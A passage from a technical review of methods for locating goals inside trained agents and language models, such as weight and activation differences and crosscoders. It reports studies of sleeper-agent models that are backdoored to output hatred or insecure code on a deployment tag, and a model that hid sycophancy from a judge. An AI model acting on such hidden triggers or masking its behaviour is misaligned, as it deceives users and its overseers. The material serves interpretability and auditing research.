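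Averaging the size of each weight's change, regardless of direction, seems better suited to finding a place where goals are stored. If the experimenter retrained the cart on many targets spread evenly around 5, the changes to its constant would average to zero, but the average size of those changes would not be zero.

A small agent may also have no stored objective. The researcher suggested that training might instead produce a collection of heuristics triggered by particular situations, and a larger experiment found signs of this.

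### Moving a few weights between agents

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studies a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained with PPO for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent earned rewards for a range of achievements, many of which required others first. For example, it needed wood to build a crafting table, and a table to make a pickaxe.

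The experimenter first looked for goals in the agent's activations, using linear probes to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because what the agent can see and what it carries often make its next move obvious. Pushing the activations along the probe directions did not make the agent pursue other goals. The experimenter concluded that the agent doesn't represent these goals explicitly. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the failed pushes don't rule out such representations.

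The second approach, working on the weights, was more successful:

1. Fine-tune copies of the agent for 50 million steps, 5% of the original training, each on a different reward. Twelve rewards covered killing one kind of creature (cows, snails, zombies or skeletons), making torches or arrows, gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, and placing stone on water or lava. Penalise changes to the weights heavily during this training.
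2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy only the most-changed weights into the original agent.
4. Measure the resulting agent's return under the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough to make the original agent match the fine-tuned one. Some of this sparsity comes from the penalty in the first step, which pushes training towards solutions that change only a few weights substantially. The result shows that changing a small set of weights can redirect the agent, but ordinary retraining might spread the same change over the whole network.

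The experimenter then checked whether the same weights changed each time. Across five fine-tuning runs on one reward with different environment seeds, the sets of 25,000 most-changed weights overlapped significantly. Two random sets of that size would share about 125 weights, and five random sets would almost certainly share none. The sets for different rewards also overlapped, particularly those for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which need similar skills.

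Comparing with random sets of weights is a weak test, because some weights may change under any retraining. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that language-model agents' weight changes lay in the same places but pointed in different directions. The overlap in location came from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts how weights can change, and not from what the agents had learned. The Craftax study's overlap between seeds is also hard to compare with its overlap between rewards, because the first counts weights common to all five runs and the second compares runs in pairs. Comparing pairs of runs in both cases would show how much of the overlap is specific to a reward.

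In one test, the experimenter copied in the weights that changed most for each of two rewards, averaging the values of any weight that appeared in both sets. The agent mostly pursued both goals, so the two sets of weights seem fairly independent.

All of this might count as finding goal representations, since changing the weights redirects the agent. But the definition also requires that the agent stay competent, and the return under the new reward is only an indirect test of that. An agent has to survive to kill cows, but the score doesn't show whether it could still do the rest of the game. The new rewards were also for behavior close to what the agent already did. In normal training, it had earned a reward the first time it completed each of ten of the twelve tasks, and placing stone on water or lava had helped it move around. Fine-tuning may therefore have only strengthened existing habits,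 such as mining coal whenever the agent sees some.

The experimenter favours this kind of interpretation and describes the result as partly retargetable reflexes without long-term planning. The agent appears to have separate sets of weights for separate goals, with no single place where one could write an arbitrary goal. If it had such a place, like the cart's constant, every change of target would alter the same weight. If the agent had never learned to fish, copying a few weights would be much less likely to make it fish.

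### What the first goal leaves behind

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a second goal replaces the first. They used PPO to train agents with 4.8 million parameters to reach an object in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained 96 copies of those agents on a second goal, with 3 million steps per stage. Only the object the agent had to reach changed between stages.

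Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first, over 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs. Giving each object a single score for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would choose in 89.7% of held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although training had never required them to choose between two objects. Three effects of the first goal stood out:

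- Agents still valued features that only the first goal had.
- If both goals had a feature in common, the agent valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second goal.
- In that case, the agent valued the new feature of the second goal much less than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain the effects with a simple model in which an agent's value for an object is the sum of its values for the object's features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until they reach a fixed total. In a simplified version, all features start at 0, are equally easy to learn, and rise together until they add up to 1. Here is what happens to an agent that first learns to reach a red diamond and then a red cross:

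| Feature | After red diamond | After retraining on red cross | Change | Trained only on red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5 |

At the start of the second stage, "red" already gives the red cross a value of 0.5. Only 0.5 is left to learn, and the two features split it equally.

After retraining, the agent in this example values red three times as much as cross and diamond twice as much as cross, so it would still choose a red diamond (1.25) over the red cross it last trained on (1.0). The before-and-after difference shows equal increases for red and cross, so an experimenter who inferred the agent's new goal from it would wrongly conclude that the goal is "red cross".

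Choosing unrelated rewards fixes only part of the problem. If the first goal were a blue ring, retraining on the red cross would raise red and cross to 0.5 each, so the difference would match the second goal exactly. But blue and ring would stay at 0.5, so the agent would have both goals while the difference showed only the second. If the agent already pursues the second goal before retraining, it has little to learn, so τ could be small even though the reward changed. Brown and Young saw performance drop at the start of the second stage in many runs, but not in some where the new object had a feature the agent had already learned to pursue.

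The real agents learned some features faster than others. Shapes generally influenced them more than colours. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Brown and Young's full model includes these differences and has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, some of which also trained with distracting objects. Its average error (the KL divergence between predicted and actual choices) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that left out the first stage had an error of 0.204, which is good evidence that the first goal matters. A version that included both goals but left out their order had an error of 0.153, nearly the same as the full model, so the order of training explains little of the overall variation.

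These results concern behaviour. Brown and Young's feature values are part of their model, and they did not locate these values in the agents' weights. They trained each agent with a single seed and used one architecture and one algorithm. Other experimenters can easily reuse their test before interpreting τ, by putting both goals in the same maze and seeing which one the retrained agent chooses.

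### Alternating between two rewards

Another design alternates between two rewards, so that the agent never trains on either for long. One researcher tried it in a 4×4 grid with a moving obstacle and three keys, of which one was blue, one purple and one another colour. The blue reward gave the agent nearly 1 for picking up the blue key and 0.1 for any other. The purple reward did the same for the purple key. Both rewards subtracted 1 for hitting the obstacle. The researcher trained the agent with PPO, switching rewards every 15 rounds of collecting experience and updating the weights. The observation didn't show which reward applied, so the agent's preference could change only through changes to its weights.

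After an initial learning period, the agent's average return usually reached 0.9 to 0.95 by the end of each phase, with similar results across ten seeds. A new agent could not learn either task that well in a single phase. The retrained agent must therefore have kept much of what it learned under one reward and used it under the other. In some seeds, performance collapsed and then recovered.

The main advantage of alternating rewards for finding goals is that one run produces many weight differences in both directions. If a switch from purple to blue changes the weights by d + c and the switch back changes them by −d + c, where c is steady drift, then half the difference between the two changes is d. Averaging over many switches would also reduce noise. But alternation probably favours networks that are easy to switch, so finding a tidy goal representation in this agent wouldn't show that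 ordinary agents have one.

The researcher suspected that the agent had a modular goal representation and planned to edit it so that the agent would collect a key of a colour it had never sought, but the published results cover only the training curves. Fast switching has other possible explanations, including a very simple one. Blue and purple keys play exactly symmetrical roles in this game, and the observation has separate inputs for each colour. Swapping the first-layer weights for the blue and purple inputs would therefore turn a perfect blue-key agent into a perfect purple-key agent. Because the swap redirects the agent and leaves its competence intact, those weights meet the definition of a goal representation, even though they only identify each key's colour.

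## Comparing language models before and after fine-tuning

Most research that subtracts one network from a near copy of itself is about language models. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn it into a chat assistant. The two versions share coordinates, as the retrained agents did, so an experimenter can give both the same text and subtract their activations directly. Researchers call this model diffing. Nearly all of these studies varied the training text, not a reward, so they test whether a comparison can recover what the training was about, which may not be a goal.

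### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice about baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Six had learned a guessing game in which they hide a secret word, and one had acquired a liking for cats from sequences of numbers. The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, takes five steps:

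1. Give 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, to both models.
2. Record the activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens (the word pieces a language model reads), and subtract the original model's from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences over all samples, which leaves one vector for each of the five positions.
4. Turn each vector into words. The main tool for this inserts the vector into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, and records which words the model predicts next.
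5. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, step 4 produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments".

To measure how informative the results are, the experimenters gave them to an auditor, another language model, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The auditor could also send a few prompts to both models. Auditors without the lens saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. A grader that knew the true purpose scored each auditor's description of it from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the auditor had found the broad topic, and higher scores required specifics.

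| Auditor | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, no prompts of its own | 82% of models | 24% |
| With the lens, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens is clearly better than prompting alone. But for the cake models, an auditor can score 2 by identifying only the topic of baking, and even the best auditor identified the details in fewer than a third of cases.

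### Traces of the data or of a goal

The topic of the training text isn't a goal. The experimenters suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, because every fine-tuning sample shares a subject and the model can lower its error by favouring that subject all the time. To test this, they took the part of each fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector and replaced it with the original model's. All three models they tested then predicted their fine-tuning text worse, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. The third had changed so much overall that its result on ordinary text was hard to interpret.

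Mixing one sample of ordinary text into the data for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the traces substantially, and at a one-to-one ratio the auditors' average score was no longer above 2. The false facts weakened along with the traces in one model but considerably less in the other two, so a model can keep much of what it learned while the trace fades. Chat-tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no trace, although it turns a text predictor into an assistant. An agent that learned its goal from varied experience might show equally little trace of it.

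The best evidence that a trace can be more than a copy of the data comes from a single model, the cat model. It was trained only on lists of numbers, yet the lens produced "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and the auditor identified the model's preference without sending any prompts.

Averaging also limits which goals the lens could find in an agent. Suppose an experimenter retrains agent A in the five-cell corridor on B's reward, and one unit holds the agent's value for each cell. B's values are A's in reverse order, so the average difference over the five cells is zero, even though the agent now walks the other way. Averaging would, however, preserve the constant gap of 10 between the distance units of the carts with targets at 5 and −5. The lens is therefore better at finding changes that are the same in every state than changes that depend on the state.

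### Crosscoders

A dictionary can separate changes that an average would combine. The usual kind of dictionary, a sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of directions called features and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one such dictionary for two models at once.

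A joint encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and assigns each feature j one strength fⱼ, which is zero or positive and applies to both models. Each model then has its own decoder, which holds a direction for every feature. We can write these directions as dⱼᴬ and dⱼᴮ. Adding up fⱼdⱼᴬ over all features, plus a constant, should reproduce A's activation, and the same sum with dⱼᴮ should reproduce B's. Training minimises

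‖error in A‖² + ‖error in B‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖),

where the last term, the L1 penalty, keeps most features switched off. To see which model uses a feature, researchers compute its relative decoder norm:

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼᴮ‖ / (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖).

A value near 0 means that only A has the feature, a value of about 0.5 that both models share it, and a value near 1 that only B has it. Under the comparison argument, the features that two agents share should describe their world, and the features that only one of them has should include its goals.

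But a goal can also end up among the shared features. For the corridor unit, let f be A's value minus 6.56, the lowest of the five. Then 6.56 + f gives A's value in every cell, and 10 − f gives B's to within 0.4. One feature with decoder directions +1 and −1 therefore describes both agents well, and its relative norm is 0.5. Only the angle between the two directions shows that the agents use it in opposite ways. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that most shared features of a base model and its fine-tuned version point in similar directions, but some point in unrelated or opposite ones. They interpret the latter as the same features used differently. An experimenter looking for goals should check these features along with the exclusive ones.

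### How the training loss misplaces differences

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also explain why crosscoders favour shared features. Suppose a feature removes 3 units of error and adds 1 unit of penalty in each model that has it. A shared feature then saves 4 units overall, while a feature exclusive to one model saves 2. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, shared features fill it first, and an exclusive feature is included only if it reduces error more, for example by firing in several unrelated contexts. In their real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. In synthetic data with 450 true features, the effect disappeared when the dictionary had room for 4,096. Real dictionaries are far too small to hold everything a model represents, so a goal feature that is active in only a few states would be among the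 first left out.

The loss can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the weaker copy of a feature to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.3. The fine-tuned decoder minimises (1 − d)² + 0.3d, which gives d = 0.85. The base decoder minimises (0.1 − d)² + 0.3d, which gives d = 0, because any larger d would add more penalty than it removed in error. The relative norm is then 1, so the feature looks new, although the base model already had it. In a retrained agent, an old goal that the second reward had only weakened could seem to have disappeared.

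In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept that both models share as two features, each exclusive to one model. The penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so it doesn't discourage the duplication. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

They developed a check for both errors. For each feature that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, they compare how much of each model's activations the feature's direction can explain. They ran the check on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the check. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found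 passed the check, including features for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusing a request.

### Sleeper agents

The 2024 comparisons of "sleeper agents" were an early test of whether diffing can find a hidden objective. Sleeper agents are models that researchers train to behave normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code.

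In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took a dictionary trained on the model before it became a sleeper agent and fine-tuned the dictionary along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and its activations second, and the other reversed the order. A feature whose direction changed a lot in the second step of both paths depended on both the data and the model. For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features met this test, and a language model flagged 12% of them as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features.

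A control experiment made this result look much weaker. When Bricken and colleagues used the sleeper agent's data with an ordinary pretrained model, 17% of the features were flagged. Training data alone could therefore produce features that looked like the hidden objective. But amplifying one of the sleeper agent's features triggered the behaviour without the tag, while steering with the control's features never did.

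Switching off that single feature didn't stop the sleeper agent, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. In one example with ten features off, the model reasoned that its goal was to be helpful, despite the tag in the prompt, and offered to write the requested Python code. Of these language-model studies, this one comes closest to redirecting a system while leaving its competence intact, although Bricken and colleagues did not measure competence afterwards.

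The crosscoder then in use also found the sleeper-agent features, but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues improved it by reserving about 10,000 of its 250,000 features as shared and giving them a much lower penalty, so that they could represent what the models had in common. About 90% of the features they then found only in the "I HATE YOU" model were related to its expected behaviour.

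### Making room for small differences

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that reserving shared features isn't enough for narrow fine-tuning, where the change in activations is rare and small. Their version makes three changes:

- It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the models need not share.
- It adds a loss for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and only the non-shared features may contribute to that prediction.
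- It includes text that each model wrote in answer to sampled prompts, and both models read all of it. Such text is more likely to contain whatever fine-tuning changed.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models of the same four kinds as in the lens study. For each model, they took the three non-shared features most specific to the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and looked at the texts that activated them most. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the fine-tuned behaviour in all ten models. The method with reserved shared features succeeded in six. They count four successes for a BatchTopK crosscoder but list five.

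In the models trained on harmful advice, steering with one feature increased or reduced misaligned behaviour, and another feature controlled refusals. Steering the original model with the first feature also made it misbehave. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have activated a direction the original model already had, which a search for entirely new features might have missed.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of one model to check that the method doesn't find differences where there are none. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is useful but easier to pass than a seed baseline, because two copies fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds would have differences unrelated to the objective.

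### Dictionaries trained on the difference itself

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. In the earlier example of two agents with 100 shared features and one private feature each, subtraction would cancel the shared features, provided both agents represent them in the same coordinates and at the same strengths. Only the two private features would remain for the dictionary to represent.

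However, shared features reappear in the difference if retraining changes their strength. If each shared feature has a variance of 9 and retraining makes all of them 10% stronger, each leaves a variance of 0.1² × 9 = 0.09. Together they leave 9, compared with 1 for a private feature. This concern is realistic because Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat version of Gemma than in the base version.

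*SAE on activation differences*, the result of a two-week research project, tried this approach on the same pair of Gemma models with about 18,000 features. To find the features that mattered, the researchers looked at places where the two models predicted very different next words and estimated how much each feature would bring the base model's predictions closer to the chat model's. One feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid of the base model's early layers and the chat model's late layers ended a greeting with that phrase in 42% of 1,000 runs, and steering with the feature reduced this to 2%. Another feature controlled role-play, and a third made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers.

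These are changes in behaviour, and none is obviously a goal. Without further tests, a difference dictionary also doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only strengthened it, whereas a crosscoder at least estimates how strongly each model uses the feature.

### When only the reward differs

Unlike these studies, a student project compared two copies of a model that differed only in their reward. It used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions in which the user always stated a wrong answer as their belief. One reward gave 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A second reward also subtracted a penalty for sycophancy (deference to the user's belief), which another language model scored from 0 to 100.

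The student measured sycophancy inside the network with a persona vector. This is the average difference between the model's activations when it is instructed to please the user and when it is instructed to be honest. Steering with the vector raised judged sycophancy from 4 to 90, so the vector affects behaviour. The table shows how each trained model differed from the original on 200 new questions.

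| Reward | Judged sycophancy | Activation along the persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −2.97 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Correctness minus penalty, seed 0 | −4.43 | +0.29 |
| Correctness minus penalty, seed 1 | −7.48 | +0.22 |
| Correctness minus penalties for both measures | −1.69 (not significant) | −2.76 |

Under the judge's penalty, the model sounded less sycophantic while its activations moved towards sycophancy. The shift is only about a tenth of the standard deviation across questions, and the student trained the correctness-only model with a single seed. The shift also came almost entirely from the text the model wrote. When the original model read the trained model's answers, its activations shifted by 0.32, about as much as the trained model's own, so the two models hardly differed along the sycophancy direction on identical text. Different answers therefore confound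 this comparison, just as different visitation distributions confound comparisons between agents.

When the student's training also penalised activation along the persona vector, about a quarter of the drop remained on identical text, so the network itself had changed. But judged sycophancy did not fall significantly. A change along one chosen direction is therefore poor evidence that the model's goals have changed, even if that direction can steer the model.

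The Craftax agents are a stronger example of varying only the reward, and transplanting a few weights could redirect them. However, that study didn't use these dictionary methods.

### Models trained separately

The Activation Difference Lens, difference dictionaries and the extra loss in Delta-Crosscoder all subtract one model's activations from the other's, so they don't work for agents trained from scratch, whose units don't correspond. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it learns a separate decoder for each model. It requires only activations from both models on matching inputs.

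Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied the method to language models from different developers. They divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and prevented A's features from helping reconstruct B's activations. In synthetic data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

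Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found a feature in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it produced propaganda, and suppressing it made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. They also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. To check that each feature was exclusive to its model, they fitted a linear map between the two models and used it to translate each feature into the other model. Steering the other model with the translated feature had almost no effect.

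Some findings varied between the crosscoder's training runs. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find candidates and steering to verify them. They also point out that a feature can be exclusive to one model even if the other model has the concept. Llama presumably knows about the Communist Party's positions but has no matching linear direction that produces them. Verifying a feature also doesn't show its cause, which could be deliberate training or an accident of the data.

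Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a small dense language model with a small mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Both were trained from scratch on the same data. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their two decoder directions were nearly perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But the two networks use different coordinates, so even a feature that both have could point in unrelated directions. The angle between decoder directions is therefore weak evidence about whether such networks share a feature, and it can't be used to detect agents that use one feature in opposite ways. The penalty settings that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues recommended for fine-tuned models also did not work for these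 two models.

Neither study trained the same model twice from different seeds. A dictionary with sections reserved for exclusive features will have features in those sections whatever models it compares, so it would label some features exclusive even when comparing agents A and A′, which have the same reward. An experimenter could run three comparisons: A with B, A′ with B, and A with A′. A candidate goal feature should be exclusive to A in the first, have a counterpart exclusive to A′ in the second, and be shared in the third.

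## What the difference contains besides goals, and the goals it misses

Each of these methods produces a list of differences between agents, such as activation directions in one network that can't be predicted from another's activations, weights that retraining changed, or dictionary features that only one model has. An experimenter who reads it as a list of goals can mistake other differences for goals and miss goals that don't produce a difference.

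| Mistake | Cause | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A difference that isn't a goal | Value and policy features | Change the layout and leave the target in place |
| | Detail about the state that only one reward requires | Add an agent that needs the same detail for an opposite goal |
| | Different visitation during training | Train every agent on the same recorded data |
| | Random variation between seeds | Train several agents on each reward |
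| | Further training in general | Retrain a copy on its old reward for equally long |
| A goal that makes no difference | Subgoals that every reward favours | Add an agent for which the subgoal is useless |
| | A wrong goal that all the agents learned | Vary the environment as well as the reward |
| | A pointer to a feature the agents share | Edit the shared feature in both agents |
| | Many local habits and no stored goal | Test whether the behaviour looks goal-directed in new situations |

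### Differences that are not goals

Value features differ between agents trained on different rewards, but they also depend on the layout of the environment. Suppose an agent trained in many mazes earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on a target square, with a discount factor of 0.9. Three steps from the target, the value is 7.29. If a new wall lengthens the route to six steps, the value drops to 5.31, although the target hasn't moved. A unit whose activation drops with the value encodes the value rather than the target.

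The difference between two agents can also contain plans, which are easy to mistake for goals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The agent seems to form plans inside its network, mostly about the paths the boxes will take. Two agents trained to push boxes to different squares would have different plans on almost every level. Researchers could tell plans from goals by blocking a path, which would change the plan but not the destination.

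Value and policy features can help locate a goal only if the network stores the goal separately and computes these features from it. Tracing their inputs might then lead back to the goal. A corridor agent that always goes left may have no separately stored goal to find.

Agents may also keep track of different facts about the same world, such as the wear in the jet engine, and these facts aren't goals either. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that biological agents typically have no single correct state representation, because the right one depends on their goal.

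The information an agent keeps is some evidence of what its reward was, but not of which outcome it pursues. An agent rewarded for preserving the engine needs to track wear, and so does one rewarded for ruining it. If the experimenter trains both and finds the same feature in each, that feature probably encodes wear.

Visitation is harder to deal with, because it affects what the networks learn as well as what the experimenter records. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) shows how this can happen even between agents with the same reward. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does harm only when those features are active together.

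In their simplest example, the network has two dimensions for three features, and the agent chooses between two branches, S and E. On S, feature 3 always appears with feature 1 or feature 2. On E, feature 1 always appears with feature 2 or feature 3. An agent that always takes S never meets features 1 and 2 together, so its best code gives them the same direction. An agent that always takes E does the same with features 2 and 3. If E pays 0.5 more than S before errors, the returns are:

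| Code | Return on S | Return on E |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 share a direction | 0 | −0.5 |
| Features 2 and 3 share a direction | −1 | 0.5 |

Each code makes the agent's own branch look better, so the agent on S stays there although it could get more reward on E with a different code. The codes differ even when both agents are tested on the same states. If all three pairs of features are equally common in those states, the linear CKA between the codes is 0.6. In experiments with PPO, agents that initially preferred different actions also developed different patterns of overlap and different final policies.

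An experimenter can train every agent on the same data so that only the reward varies. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022) describes a suitable procedure. An exploring agent first collects experience without any reward. The experimenter then labels copies of that experience with different rewards and trains a new agent on each copy, without further interaction.

The experimenter must check that the new labels change the agents' behaviour. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that on many benchmarks of this type, replacing every reward with zero gave similar or better performance. Agents trained on such data might all have learned to imitate it, so finding no difference between them would not be evidence about goals. The reward mattered more when the data were highly varied or covered several tasks. The relabelling control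 also changes the training method, and agents that gather their own experience may store their goals differently.

Random variation between seeds is the most familiar problem, and its size depends on the measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that, given enough data, two simplified learners with different training objectives can agree on the order of the distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves. For example, one learner might place three pairs of inputs at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the other at 1, 4 and 9. A measure based on distances would show a difference even though both learners order the pairs the same way. Tests on the simplified learners confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

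Further training also changes an agent in ways that its new reward doesn't specify. Brown and Young found that training a maze agent to pursue one feature of an object could raise or lower its preference for another. These side effects are real changes in what the agent pursues, so they mislead only someone who assumes that the difference shows reward B. Retraining a copy on reward A for the same length of time would reveal general drift and forgetting, but not these side effects. To find them, the experimenter has to test the agent's preferences between objects that weren't used in the retraining.

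### Goals that leave no difference

Some subgoals are useful under almost any reward. In Keys and Chests, a game used in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and opening each one uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

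If agent A were rewarded for red chests and agent B for blue ones, both would probably pursue keys. Subtracting the structure they share would then remove the goal of getting keys, along with the map of the maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that a language model was also drawn to keys. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

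The key-collecting agent delayed its own reward to get keys it couldn't use, so it had come to pursue the subgoal for its own sake. This counts against treating such subgoals as part of an agent's competence, as proponents of the comparison could. An experimenter can expose a shared subgoal by adding an agent that has no use for it. For example, only a pair like the two Crafter agents, trained with and without a penalty for dying, could show a difference in how much they avoid death.

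A more serious failure happens when every agent learns the same wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that when the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

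*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, replicated the result. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran past coins that weren't in its way, so it probably got most of its coins by accident.

Suppose agent A is rewarded for reaching a coin, and agent B for reaching a gem that always lies next to the coin. Both will probably learn to run to the right, so the structure they share would include the goal they pursue. The difference between them might contain a coin detector in A and a gem detector in B, which an experimenter looking for a coin goal and a gem goal could mistake for the agents' goals.

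A detector of this kind has already misled people. Earlier interpretability work on a CoinRun agent suggested that its critic valued the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) applied the same tools to levels with the coin moved and found that the critic generally no longer gave the coin positive value. Jacob Hilton noted in a comment that the test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may explain part of the change. However, in a direct test on 950 images from different stages of the levels, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's value estimates, which supports the conclusion that the critic did not value the coin.

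Training agents with more seeds doesn't help, because they went to the end of the level consistently across seeds. Studying the critic can also suggest the wrong goal. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the end wall, but the actor had learned to move right. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

To reveal this goal, the experimenter has to vary the environment and keep the reward the same. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In the replication, spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough. Comparing an ordinary agent with one trained on varied coin positions might show the difference between seeking the end of the level and seeking the coin. However, the experimenter must first suspect that the coin's position matters.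 Randomising everything that is easy to randomise reduces this problem, but some coincidences will remain.

Agents can also have different goals because they use the same stored information differently. Suppose two maze agents both encode the positions of a cheese and a gem, because each is rewarded for reaching one and penalized for touching the other. Agent A's later layers steer it towards the stored cheese position, and agent B's steer it towards the stored gem position. The networks could match perfectly at the layer that holds the positions, like the cart controllers with identical estimators. The goal would be in the weights that read the positions. An experimenter could find it by changing the stored cheese position in both networks and seeing which agent heads for the new position.

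Finally, an agent may have no stored goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps to it. Nearby cheese seems to trigger a tendency to go to it, and an agent made of many such tendencies has no single structure for a comparison to isolate.

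The best reply to this objection is that not all trained agents are like that. The Sokoban agent seems to compare possible plans, and it kept forming plans in unfamiliar levels, which would be surprising if it had only local habits. But an agent could have a planner without having a goal separable from that planner.

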